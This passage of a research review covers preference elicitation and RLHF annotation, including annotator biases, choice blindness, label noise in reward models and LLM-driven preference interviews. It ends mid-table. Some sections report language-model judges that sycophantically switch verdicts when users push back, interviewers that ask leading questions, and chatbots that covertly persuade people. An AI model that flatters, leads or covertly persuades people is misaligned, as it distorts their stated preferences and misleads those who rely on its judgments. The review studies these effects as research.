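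Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, using videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. After exclusions, each group had 46 people.

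People who had watched the bad driving favoured caution more than those who had watched the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had watched the bad driving would have the more cautious average about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so the effect on ordinary answers could be larger or smaller.

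These annotators' caution is sensible if the car drives badly, but a developer makes an error by treating that preference as a fixed value and training a much better car on it. Dandekar and colleagues illustrated both cases with a simulated agent crossing a grid with cliffs. When the agent moved without random errors, preferences based on perfect control gave an average return of 7.9, compared with 3.5 for preferences based on frequent slips. When the agent did slip often, the cautious preferences worked better, at −7.4 compared with −8.5. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling annotators about the system's known limits, or regularly showing them its current behaviour.

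People can also answer differently when they know their answers will train an AI system. In 2024, Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool reported five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the split. People rejected unfair offers more often when they knew their decisions would train an AI system to make proposals. They gave up money to do this even when they would never benefit from the trained system, and many kept doing it in a later session that wasn't used for training.

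This matters most for systems that learn from everyday behaviour, because people may start to act differently once they know a system is learning from them. It is less clearly a problem for paid annotation, since RLHF annotators generally know they are training a model, and a developer might well want them to answer as teachers instead of as customers. But developers shouldn't treat clicks from unsuspecting users and labels from annotators as interchangeable, because the two can differ even if they come from the same people.

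### Annotators who miss a swap

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators show the same choice blindness as the people whose chosen photographs were swapped. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. After some of the choices, Wu showed them one response on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for their reasons. Four times per person, this was the response they had rejected.

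The participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). One had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. After the swap, they praised the other response for its accuracy, although it called Lucifer a planet.

People who missed a swap may still have had a stable preference. They had read two unfamiliar texts and couldn't compare them again on the next page. Someone who would pick the same response every time could still forget which one it was. The written reasons support this. In 34.5% of the swaps, people gave reasons that matched their original choice, even though a different response was on the screen. In 21%, the reasons matched the swapped response, and in 35.5% they were too vague to match either.

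Measuring stability would have required showing people the same pairs again, which Wu leaves to future work. The swaps also came after the annotators had chosen, so in an ordinary project the correct label would already be recorded. The experiment does show that written reasons are poor evidence that a label is right. If a software fault reversed some labels, asking annotators to confirm and explain their choices would catch few of the errors.

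Wu also tested fifteen language models that developers might use as judges in place of people. Each model compared 200 pairs of responses and was then calmly told, falsely, that it had preferred the other response. Its earlier answers remained in the conversation, so it could check. Nine models accepted the false statement no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. When the earlier answers contained only a choice and no reasons, four models became much more likely to accept it. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six of the fifteen models almost never accepted the statement, with or without reasons in their earlier answers.

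Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the user correctly described the model's choice but called the other response much better and urged the model to reconsider, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. Replacing human annotators with these models would therefore remove the memory problem in many of the models but add a strong tendency to agree with the user. The fifteen models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may differ for newer ones. Also, when a model scores responses automatically, no user argues with it, though the text it evaluates may contain such arguments.

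### How many wrong labels can a reward model absorb?

In the third experiment, Wu trained two sizes of reward model on about 160,000 pairs from HH-RLHF after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The reward margin is the average amount by which a model scores the preferred response above the rejected one. Swapping 16% of the labels halved this margin for the smaller model, and swapping 33% halved it for the larger one.

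Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher, fell much less. It dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. Developers who monitor only accuracy would probably not notice anything wrong.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this difference. If the better response wins a share p of comparisons and a share s of labels is swapped at random, it wins

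p′ = (1 − s) × p + s × (1 − p)

of the recorded comparisons. For a utility gap of 2, p is 0.88. With 20% of labels swapped, p′ is 0.73, which the formula converts to a gap of about 1. The margin has halved, but the better response still has the higher score, and accuracy depends only on which score is higher. A smaller margin is therefore not by itself a worse ranking. It can weaken the training signal, but if every gap shrinks by the same factor, the developer can compensate by rescaling the scores.

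Wu also tested whether the corrupted reward models select worse responses. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest, and the model trained on the original labels then scored that selection. Responses selected by the uncorrupted model scored 0.335 higher than randomly selected ones. This gain shrank as the share of swapped labels rose, and disappeared at 50%, where the labels are random. Even so, the scores that every corrupted model gave its own selections rose as it chose from more responses. This happens with any scoring rule, even a random one, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two.

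The damage from wrong labels also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, both reward models lost nearly all of their signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins did much less damage. Wu connects this to choice blindness, since people should be most likely to miss a swap when the responses are similar. But the experiment reversed every close call, whereas an annotator who can't decide would get about half of them right, so the experiment is closer to a consistent bias on close calls than to indecision.

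Nobody knows what share of real labels is wrong in this sense. Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Errors could explain this, since two people who each independently identify the better response 67.5% of the time would agree about 56% of the time. But the same figure could come from people with stable preferences that differ, in which case the labels aren't wrong.

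Random swaps also leave out the consistent errors that framing produces. If annotators favour confident-sounding responses because of how the instructions describe quality, the reward model learns to favour them too. Its margin may not shrink, and its accuracy may look good because the test labels come from annotators who read the same instructions. Neither of Wu's two measures would reveal the bias unless the test labels were collected by asking in a different way.

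### Whose judgment is it supposed to be?

In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) treat RLHF as partly survey research, because it selects people, asks them questions and combines the answers. They also compare it to content moderation, because the results determine what a system may produce. They studied OpenAI's public documents since 2017 and conclude that current practice falls short of survey standards in defining the population, showing that the questions measure what they are meant to measure, and combining and interpreting the answers. They add that companies disclose too little for outsiders to evaluate the process.

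Pollsters normally specify the population their sample represents, how they selected respondents and the exact wording of their questions. RLHF differs from polling most in its instructions and sampling. Pollsters try not to tell people what a good answer is, whereas annotators are given instructions on how to interpret good behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues used 40 contractors who didn't represent any wider population, and chose them partly because they agreed with the researchers' own judgments. Selecting people for agreement would invalidate an opinion poll, but it is a sensible way to hire people to apply a company's guidelines.

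So whether these departures are faults depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge, provide evidence about facts or a community's views, or hold some authority to decide how the system should behave. The table shows what each role implies for a question whose wording favours one answer.

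| Role | What annotators should report | Damage from slanted wording |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the designers would decide | Errors that the designers can find by answering a sample themselves |
| Evidence about facts | What is true, such as whether a drug dose is correct | Errors in the same direction, which a majority vote won't remove |
| Evidence about a community | What its members think, such as whether a word is offensive | A distorted estimate, as in a poll |
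| Authority | What the system should do, as representatives of the public | Whoever writes the question gains influence over the decision |

If annotators extend the designers' judgment, it hardly matters whether they have stable preferences of their own. They only need to predict what the designers would choose, much as an employee can apply a returns policy without having an opinion on it. Constructed preferences are most damaging under the authority model, because if a representative panel opposes a behaviour under one wording and accepts it under another, the developer has no outside standard for deciding which answer is right.

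The effect of filtering also depends on the annotators' role. If they are meant to apply the designers' standard of harm, the designers can drop the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators whenever the rest match that standard better. If the annotators represent the public, the same filter removes people who find the prompts less harmful, which changes the outcome of the vote. Coyne similarly argues that it makes little sense to treat annotators as stakeholders and then exclude them for disagreeing with the designers or with each other.

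Coyne recommends separating the judgments and assigning each to a suitable role. Designers could decide the system's tone, people with relevant knowledge could check medical facts, and a representative group could decide whether the system should take a position on a political controversy. The questions would depend on the role. Annotators asked "Which best fits company policy?" are extending the designers' judgment, while those asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" are providing evidence about a community.

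Coyne makes a philosophical argument and calls for experiments on how much such instructions change annotators' answers. But the argument identifies a source of disagreement unrelated to unstable preferences. Ouyang and colleagues instructed their contractors to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". As Coyne points out, a contractor can't tell from this whether to apply the company's standards, the community's or their own. Three contractors with stable views could each choose a different standard, and the reward model would learn a mixture of the three.

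## Which ways of being asked do people accept?

Paid annotators answer questions because it is their job, but a traveller can close the app, tap anything to reach the end, or answer carefully and then ignore the recommendation. The expected value of information assumes that everyone answers. One question in the three-flight example was worth $44 per traveller. If 40% of travellers skip it and get flight C as before, it is worth about $26. An easier question worth $30 that 95% of travellers answer would do better, at $28.50. Skipping does more damage if the people who skip differ from the rest. If hurried business travellers skip most often, a company that learns from its customers' answers will underestimate how much people care about punctuality.

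### What counts as acceptance

Comparisons, ratings, critiques of examples and conversation are different interaction modes, or ways a system can ask people about their preferences. Researchers can measure how well people accept these modes using several methods.

| Measure | What researchers record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The share of people who finish | People who finish by tapping at random |
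| Time | Minutes, or rounds of question and answer | Whether people thought the time well spent |
| Error | How often people contradict themselves, or switch to another option after seeing them all | A bias that affects both answers equally |
| Effort | How hard people say the task was | Whether they would work harder for a better result |
| Perceived control | How far people feel they steered the process | Whether their input changed the result |
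| Trust | Whether people believe or follow the recommendation | Whether the recommendation deserves it |

*Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2006 study by Aloysius and colleagues that compared two ways of finding how much weight a decision aid should give each attribute. People either rated each attribute separately, for example giving salary 9 out of 10 for importance and holidays 5, or compared attributes in pairs, which forced them to make explicit trade-offs. They accepted the system less when they compared pairs. They also found the task harder, felt more torn and thought the system less accurate, though its advice wasn't necessarily any worse. This is a problem for utility elicitation, which has to measure trade-offs such as how much salary someone would give up for a longer holiday. Separate ratings let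 people avoid thinking about them.

Trust also depends on whether people can see what a question is for. Pommeranz and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Kramer, in which consumers were more likely to choose a recommendation that matched their measured preferences when they could easily see how the questions had measured those preferences.

### Forty people looking for a flat

Most tests of regret-based questioning used simulated renters, so they could not show whether the questions annoy people. In *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2010) studied 40 real users of UTPREF, which helps students find rental housing. The system keeps an incomplete generalized additive model of the user's preferences and uses minimax regret to recommend a flat. The researchers wanted to know whether UTPREF found good flats, whether people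 understood and accepted minimax regret, and whether theoretically valid questions measured preferences more accurately.

Boutilier's 2014 lecture slides show that comparison and bound queries for such a model can cover whole flats or just a few attributes. For example, a system might ask, "If everything else stayed as it is in your current flat, would you rather have a furnished basement or an unfurnished top floor?"

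Boutilier (2009), in *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features*, summarises a user study with Braziunas that was then under review and probably this one. People found minimax regret comprehensible and reasonably intuitive, and they were very satisfied with the process. The system reached nearly optimal decisions, and using it took people much less time and effort than searching even a small database. Some query types were more acceptable than others, but Boutilier doesn't say which and gives no figures. He also concluded that the machinery for asking theoretically sound questions was "overkill", even though simple additive models weren't realistic.

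People would plausibly accept minimax regret because its guarantee is reassuring. Their acceptance wouldn't show that the questions were neutral, since a tenant whose answers were swayed by a leading question would find the guarantee just as reassuring.

### Effort that people don't mind

Pommeranz and colleagues asked 32 people, mostly students and researchers in information technology, to express their holiday preferences in eight ways. There were 27 possible holidays, with three options each for location, accommodation and type of trip. Ordering all 27 took the most effort, and people liked it least. Ordering or rating the separate attributes took little effort, and people liked it fairly well.

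People didn't always like a task less when it took more effort, though. In some tasks, they gave their ratings with the AffectButton, a drawn face whose expression changes as the user moves the mouse. The table shows average scores, with liking and effort on seven-point scales. The last column shows how well people thought the resulting list of holidays matched their preferences.

| Method | Liking | Effort | Quality of list |
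|---|---|---|---|
| Rating holidays on a nine-point scale | 3.9 | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| Rating holidays with the face | 4.2 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Rating separate attributes on a nine-point scale | 4.2 | 1.9 | 6.0 |

People liked the face about as much as the ordinary scale, even though the face took more effort to use. Pommeranz and colleagues suggest that people will accept extra effort if it lets them express more.

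But the face also produced worse lists, partly because of how the program scored the holidays. The face records pleasure, arousal and dominance, each from −1 to 1, and the program added the three numbers to score each holiday. An angry face combines low pleasure with high arousal and dominance, so it scores −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. A surprised face has high pleasure and arousal but low dominance, so it scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The program therefore gave the same score to a holiday that made someone angry and one that pleasantly surprised them. Pommeranz and colleagues accept that this method was too simple. Adding the pleasure score to people's ordinary ratings did slightly improve predictions of how they ordered the holidays themselves.

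Another task started from a random holiday and let people change one attribute at a time until they reached their favourite. From there, they searched for their least favourite in the same way. People found this harder than ordering the levels of each attribute (3.0 against 2.0 for effort) and less intuitive, but it could reveal preferences that an additive model can't represent. With additive utility, the best holiday has the best level of every attribute and the worst holiday has the worst, so the two should differ on every attribute unless the person is indifferent to one. For 34% of participants, the two holidays shared at least one level. Someone might love camping in Scandinavia and hate camping in the Alps. However, a participant who stopped the second search early would also have left at least one level unchanged.

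To find out how much detail people volunteer, Pommeranz and colleagues had 41 people rate 30 songs and 30 pictures of famous people online. Participants had to give each item a thumbs up, thumbs down or neutral rating, and could then add stars, then a face, then their own words. They usually stopped after the required rating. On average, they gave 2.10 levels of detail for items they liked, 1.85 for those they disliked and 1.57 for those they felt neutral about. A system that relies on voluntary detail will therefore collect more detail about what people like than about what they dislike.

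The researchers advise against pressing people with a neutral opinion for more detail, because they may find it annoying. Following this advice should also improve the data, since these people are the most likely to give non-attitudes. The evidence that people prefer the face to a finer scale is weaker. People stopped at the face more often than at the stars, but the difference was not statistically significant, and everyone had to give stars before reaching the face.

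Eight people tried four prototypes for a rarer and more important decision, choosing a job. One was a chat with a virtual agent run by a hidden person. The others used movable sticky notes, ready-made profiles such as "family-oriented", and charts of how well each job offer fitted the user's interests. People liked seeing how their preferences affected the ranking of job offers, and said this gave them more control over their profile. They found the chat natural but slow and vague. Most liked starting from a ready-made profile, though they had trouble fitting themselves into just one. All eight had backgrounds in fields such as artificial intelligence, design and linguistics, and they answered on behalf of a fictional 35-year-old father. So the study can suggest ideas, but it can't show which prototype best captures a person's own preferences.

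Pommeranz and colleagues drew four guidelines from the three studies:

1. Let people give more detail if they want to.
2. Consider affective feedback, such as the face, as a way to give that detail.
3. Show interests, preferences and outcomes together, so that people immediately see how a change in one affects the others.
4. Let people start from a profile or a few interests, with default preferences they can change.

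### Reacting to examples

In example critiquing, the system shows a few options and the user points out what is wrong with them. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, argue that system-led questions can push people into stating preferences they don't have, and that example critiquing avoids this.

| Option | Rent (Swiss francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
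|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes |
| 2 | 500 | Room | 32 | Yes |
| 3 | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No |
| 4 | 600 | Studio | 5 | No |
| 5 | 650 | Apartment | 32 | No |
| 6 | 700 | Studio | 2 | Yes |
| 7 | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No |

The student wants a low rent, no furniture and a journey of less than ten minutes, and option 4, a studio, is the best compromise. Suppose the system first asks whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment. She doesn't care, but she knows that apartments usually come unfurnished, so she picks "apartment". The system then marks option 4 down for being a studio and may recommend option 3 or 7 instead. Viappiani and colleagues call her answer a means objective, something a person asks for because they expect it to bring what they really want.

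With example critiquing, the student sees option 1 and objects that it is furnished, so the system shows option 3. She objects that it is too far away, and the system finds option 4. This works only if the system stores all her objections. A system that searches only for something similar to the last option would go from option 3 to option 7, because both are apartments. When she objected to option 7's rent, it would return to option 3, and she would never see option 4.

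Objections are easy to make, because the student only has to notice a problem with an option she is shown. They are harder to turn into utilities. If she says that 14 minutes is too far, she would presumably rather live closer at the same rent, but we can't tell whether she would pay 10 francs more for that or 200.

Viappiani and colleagues turn each objection into a penalty and add the penalties up. For someone who wants at least 30 square metres, the penalty for a flat of x square metres might be 0 if x is 30 or more, 1 if x is below 25, and 0.2 × (30 − x) in between. A flat of 27 square metres then has a penalty of 0.6. The user said only that they wanted more space, so the designer has to decide how quickly the penalty rises and how it compares with the penalty for a long journey. The designer also can't tell whether someone who never mentions noise doesn't mind it or hasn't thought about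 it.

To get people to consider more attributes, Viappiani and colleagues suggest options that would appeal to a user who has some preference they haven't yet mentioned. Without suggestions, someone who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life might see only three-kilogram models and never think to ask for a lighter one. In one study, 40 people used the tool both with and without suggestions. The study measured decision accuracy, the share of people who still wanted the option they had found after reviewing all the others. Suggestions raised decision accuracy by up to 78%, with about the same effort.

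Showing someone a light laptop might reveal an existing preference for light laptops, or it might create one. If the suggestions had created only temporary preferences, people should have changed their choices more often after seeing the whole catalogue, but they changed them less often. However, they had just seen the suggestions, so this check can't detect a lasting influence.

Free reactions can also take a long time. Boutilier's lecture slides describe companies that use a program to find the cheapest way to divide contracts among many suppliers. The buyer objects that one supplier gets too much business, sees a new allocation with a higher total cost, and objects again. Buyers often repeat this hundreds of times before they are satisfied.

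### Systems that keep asking

In 2010, Maya Cakmak, Crystal Chao and Andrea Thomaz had 24 people teach simple concepts to a humanoid robot called Simon. In one version the robot asked a question on every turn, in another it asked only under certain conditions, and in a third it waited until the teacher invited a question. The robot learned better when it could ask, but some people found the constant questions annoying. Saleema Amershi and colleagues drew on this study in a 2014 review and warned developers against treating people as oracles who only supply labels.

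Easier questions might make a long series more bearable. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) presents a method for robots that learn by asking people to choose between two paths. It picks pairs with a large regret, which tend to differ a lot in value. In one driving task, simulated users picked the better path 96% of the time, compared with 92% when the pairs were chosen using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A large difference in value should also make the answers less sensitive to wording or position, which matter most in close calls. But "easy" here means only that the model predicts few mistakes, and comparing two complicated manoeuvres could tire a real person even if one is much better.

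Another way to reduce the burden is to let people use their own terms. In *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani give the example of a "safe" car, which might mean child restraints to a parent and good brakes to someone who drives fast. Their system asks whether the user considers particular cars safe, but only until it has enough information to recommend one. If the user's definition of safety requires side airbags and no car within the budget has them, the system doesn't need the rest of the definition. Boutilier and colleagues expect this to make elicitation much less burdensome, although the experiments in Boutilier's 2009 slides used randomly generated preferences.

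People may also be unsure what they gained from answering questions. Tix, in *Better Results Through Ambiguity Resolution*, expected users to prefer the output an AI model produced after asking them clarifying questions, but in the initial results about half preferred the output from their original prompt alone.

### When the popular question is the biased one

A leading question can be very easy to answer because it suggests an answer. In the three-flight example, the wording that led 88% of travellers to say yes might well score better than a neutral question on time, effort and completion. But it left travellers worse off than if the assistant had not asked.

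Two of Pommeranz and colleagues' guidelines, offering ready-made profiles and showing outcomes alongside preferences, carry a similar risk. A ready-made profile saves effort by suggesting many values at once, but in Sun and colleagues' apartment study, even a suggested midpoint shifted people's answers. A job seeker who starts from a career-oriented profile and changes a few settings may state different preferences than if they had started from a family-oriented one. Researchers could test this by assigning the starting profile at random. Showing outcomes alongside preferences lets people notice when the system has misunderstood them. But if they adjust their preferences until the list of outcomes looks right, the result may depend on which options are listed, just as people's choices between apartments changed when a third one was added.

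People sometimes like the methods that work well. Pommeranz and colleagues' holiday study measured both in the same people, and rating the separate attributes was easy, fairly popular and produced lists that people thought matched their preferences well. The face was just as popular but did worse. The study didn't vary how the holidays were described, though, so even a list that matched someone's stated preferences could change with different descriptions. Viappiani and colleagues' check didn't vary the descriptions either. The framing experiments measured how far answers moved, but not whether people minded the questions.

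None of the studies of acceptance described here varied both the interaction mode and the wording in the same experiment, so none measured the conflict directly. To do so, researchers could have people search for flights using comparisons, ratings or critiques, and describe the flights as "80% on time" to half of each group and "20% late" to the other half. For each mode, they would record how much the wording changed people's final choices, how many people gave up, and how satisfied the rest were.

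## What changes when a language model asks the questions?

In the systems described so far, a designer wrote the questions, or at least their templates, before anyone answered. A language model can write each question during the conversation, so the respondent is usually the first person to read it.

### A question written on the spot

The developer describes the task to the model and asks it for a question. The respondent answers in their own words. The model adds the answer to its record, which might be the whole transcript, a written summary or a set of numerical weights, and uses that record to write the next question. At the end, the same model or another one makes a decision from the record. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes a typical set of instructions. The model asks one question at a time and then writes a profile of the user's preferences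 for a second assistant to use. It cites something the user said as evidence for each preference and leaves out topics on which the user has no strong preference.

Suppose a traveller is flying to a family wedding. The model asks, "What would make a flight a bad choice for this trip?" The traveller answers that they would hate to miss Friday's rehearsal dinner and want to spend about $300. The model finds a $300 flight that lands three hours before the dinner and a $360 flight that lands five hours before. It asks, "Would you pay $60 more to land two hours earlier?" The traveller thinks three hours is plenty and says no.

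A second version of the conversation changes only the last question, which now begins, "Since you'd hate to miss the dinner, would you pay..." The traveller is more likely to say yes, because the new phrase implies that the cheaper flight is risky. The phrase also sounds attentive because it repeats the traveller's own words. If the profile records only that the traveller will pay $60 to land earlier, the assistant that books the flight can't tell that the reason came from the question.

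### Five minutes with GPT-4

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) called this approach generative active task elicitation (GATE) and tested it in an experiment with 388 people. GPT-4 spent five minutes asking people which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Depending on the group, it asked open-ended questions, yes-or-no questions, or invented examples for people to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. In the article task, two more groups labelled existing articles, which the system picked either at random or for variety.

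Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from what they had said or written. Its score was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. If it predicted an 80% chance of a yes, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The researchers also measured how quickly the score rose during the five minutes.

Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs in all three areas, although the bread study was too small to establish a difference. The other two kinds of question also did better than paragraphs in most comparisons. People generally found answering questions less mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, especially when they only had to say yes or no or judge an example.

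Paragraphs probably did worse partly because people don't know all their own rules until they see specific cases. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Participants who wrote about articles rated how well their paragraph covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test articles and 3.9 afterward.

The instructions required GPT-4 to ask short, informative questions without jargon, but didn't require neutral wording. In one conversation, a participant said that stealing bread to survive isn't immoral. GPT-4 then asked about the role of social structures in "creating situations where someone might feel compelled to steal a loaf of bread". The question assumes that social structures help create such situations, which the participant hadn't said.

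### Letting a calculation choose the question

GPT-4 chose which question would be most informative. Hybrid systems make that choice with a Bayesian calculation and use the language model mainly for wording. In OPEN, a system introduced in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024), the calculation selects the most informative comparison and a language model turns it into an ordinary question. In the paper's user studies, OPEN did better than existing methods that used only a language model or only Bayesian selection.

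*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) added other kinds of question, such as which of two considerations matters more and whether the user has any firm limits. Its system recommends investment portfolios and keeps 200 weighted guesses about the investor's utility function. It picks the question that should most reduce its uncertainty about how the investor would rank the portfolios. This differs slightly from choosing by expected value of information, because a question can score well by settling the order of two portfolios the investor would never buy. A language model also converts free-text answers into evidence about the weights, so "I love volatility" raises the estimate of risk tolerance.

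The system's average regret was 0.28 after one question, compared with 0.68 for OPEN, and fell to 0.04 after five questions. Most of the early advantage came from survey data about real investors and an early search for the considerations that mattered to each user. A version that had both but asked only for comparisons started just as well. For two of the five investor profiles, it also ended with lower regret than the full system, because the full system's recommendations got worse after the first few questions.

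But the investors were another language model playing characters with fixed utility functions. *BED-LLM* (2025) also found that calculating the most informative question works better than plain prompting, using 200 simulated film fans. These tests can't show how wording affects real people. The calculation in Tiwari and colleagues' system also wouldn't account for a leading phrase, because it interprets each answer according to the question's template, and the language model chooses the words afterwards.

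### When an hour of questions doesn't help

A longer interview doesn't necessarily reveal more about what someone would choose. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked ten questions on set topics and then three to five follow-ups based on the answers. The participants then responded to 25 dilemmas between competing values or obligations, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers.

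GPT-5 predicted people's answers correctly 40.0% of the time with the full transcript and 39.2% of the time with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants would have scored 40.7%. Follow-up questions tailored to the person were no better than four fixed ones. For 85% of the wrong predictions on multiple-choice questions, a second model found nothing in the transcript that pointed to the person's choice over the alternatives.

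These results probably differ from Li and colleagues' because in their study GPT-4 asked about the same kind of case it later had to predict, whereas these interviews covered people's lives more generally. A travel assistant would probably learn more from asking someone about flights for five minutes than from asking about their life for an hour.

In an experiment with 41 students, *Can AI interview?* (Rogers and Carlsen, 2026) found that an AI interviewer asked more than twice as many questions as human interviewers and collected about 65% more text. Only students with the AI interviewer skipped any questions. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) rated their AI interviewer above the midpoint of the scale for impartiality, but each saw only their own interview, so they couldn't know whether the model had worded its questions differently for someone else.

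### Wording that follows the answers

An AI interviewer that reads from a fixed questionnaire can shuffle the questions and answer options, as *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) reports for voice interviewers. Researchers can also write two versions of a question and compare the answers. Neither method works as usual when the model writes its own questions, because the wording differs between respondents and depends on what each has already said. Su and colleagues found that questions on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.61 across participants, where 1 means identical in meaning, compared with 0.34 for questions on different topics.

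When a model repeats people's own concerns back to them, the resulting bias can be hidden in the overall results. Suppose a travel company's model interviews 100 travellers who are all indifferent between a fast flight and a cheap one. By chance, half mention delays first and half mention fares. The model repeats each person's concern in its next question, which favours the matching flight as much as a utility gap of 0.5 would. About 62% of the first group then pick the fast flight, compared with 38% of the second. The travellers still split evenly overall, so the company sees no bias. But it wrongly concludes that the two groups have different tastes and books different flights for them.

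Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's questions had changed people's views. For each test question, they compared the share of yes answers among people GPT-4 had interviewed with the share among people who had written a paragraph, and found no sign of a shift. This is some evidence against a push in one direction, but the comparison would miss the bias in the example, where the average stays at 50%.

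A model that tends to agree with people may also reinforce their early answers instead of testing them. In earlier experiments with language models as judges, most models switched their verdict when a user disagreed. But people don't always see chatbots as sycophantic. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants who had discussed their opinions with a chatbot rated its sycophancy at about 4.5 out of 9 on average, just below the neutral point.

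Developers may also be rewarding interviewers for the wrong things. *SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) presents an interviewer that simulates how a conversation might continue and picks the direction with the highest expected score. The score rises when the interview covers planned topics or finds relevant new ones, and falls as the number of questions grows. It doesn't reward neutral wording, so a leading question that draws a detailed answer could score well.

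No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to leading or neutral questions written by a language model and measured how their stated preferences changed. The closest evidence concerns what happens after the questions. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then reviewed three recommendations, two of which broke one of the requirements in the instructions.

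| Recommendation | Accepted unchanged, no questions | Accepted unchanged, after two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Met every requirement | 61% | 76% |
| Broke one requirement | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions also spent less time reviewing the recommendations (55 seconds versus 81). They were more likely to accept a faulty recommendation when the fault concerned a topic they had answered a question about (60% versus 43%). For example, the assistant might ask whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that they could install but that would arrive a week too late.

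Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations matched people's answers, while people who weren't asked questions got a random option. But that match didn't justify missing the late delivery. If a leading question gives the assistant a false idea of what someone wants, that person has a chance to notice the mistake when they see the recommendation, but being asked seems to make people check less carefully.

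### Persuading someone and leading them

Studies of persuasion give some idea of how much a conversation with a model can change what people want. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, largely because they supplied more information more quickly. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which people debated a language model and were told it was either an AI or another person. They argued back less when they thought it was an AI, and were persuaded more. People might also be slower to object to an AI's leading question, but these studies didn't test that.

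Covert persuasion in everyday use has much less effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a custom chatbot. For eight weeks, some people's chatbots covertly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted the conversation. This moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by an estimated 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

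The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added prompts to encourage conversations about economics, 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw it mention the subject. A system that elicits preferences chooses the topic, so a smaller experiment in the same study is a better guide to its influence. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a balanced view or, without telling them, a favourable one. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as much as eight weeks of covert argument moved views on basic income (0.034). Three weeks later, the effect was still 0.10.

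These figures don't limit how much wording can change an answer, because persuasion researchers measure whether people's views have changed by asking everyone the same question afterwards. A leading question can affect a decision by changing one answer, even if the person's view stays the same. The traveller who agreed to pay $60 may decide an hour later that three hours was plenty, but by then the assistant has booked the flight. If the model had persuaded the traveller instead, they would still want the earlier flight, and the recorded preference would be accurate even if the model should not have persuaded them.

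In studies modelled on the disease problem, changing only the wording shifted choices by 22 points on average. The open conversation shifted support for basic income by about as much, though the topics are too different for a direct comparison.

### Models that answer in a person's place

An assistant can also guess a user's preferences without asking questions. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three language models make 240 choices between two hotel rooms for a user. The researchers fitted the logistic formula to these choices to estimate each model's willingness to pay for each feature. For example, a model's willingness to pay for a harbour view is HK$264 if the view adds as much to a room's appeal as a HK$264 discount would. They then swapped the order of the two rooms and repeated the test.

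| Extra price per night (HK$), original order → swapped | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests in an earlier study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 → 193 | 116 → 365 | 264 → 241 | 771 |
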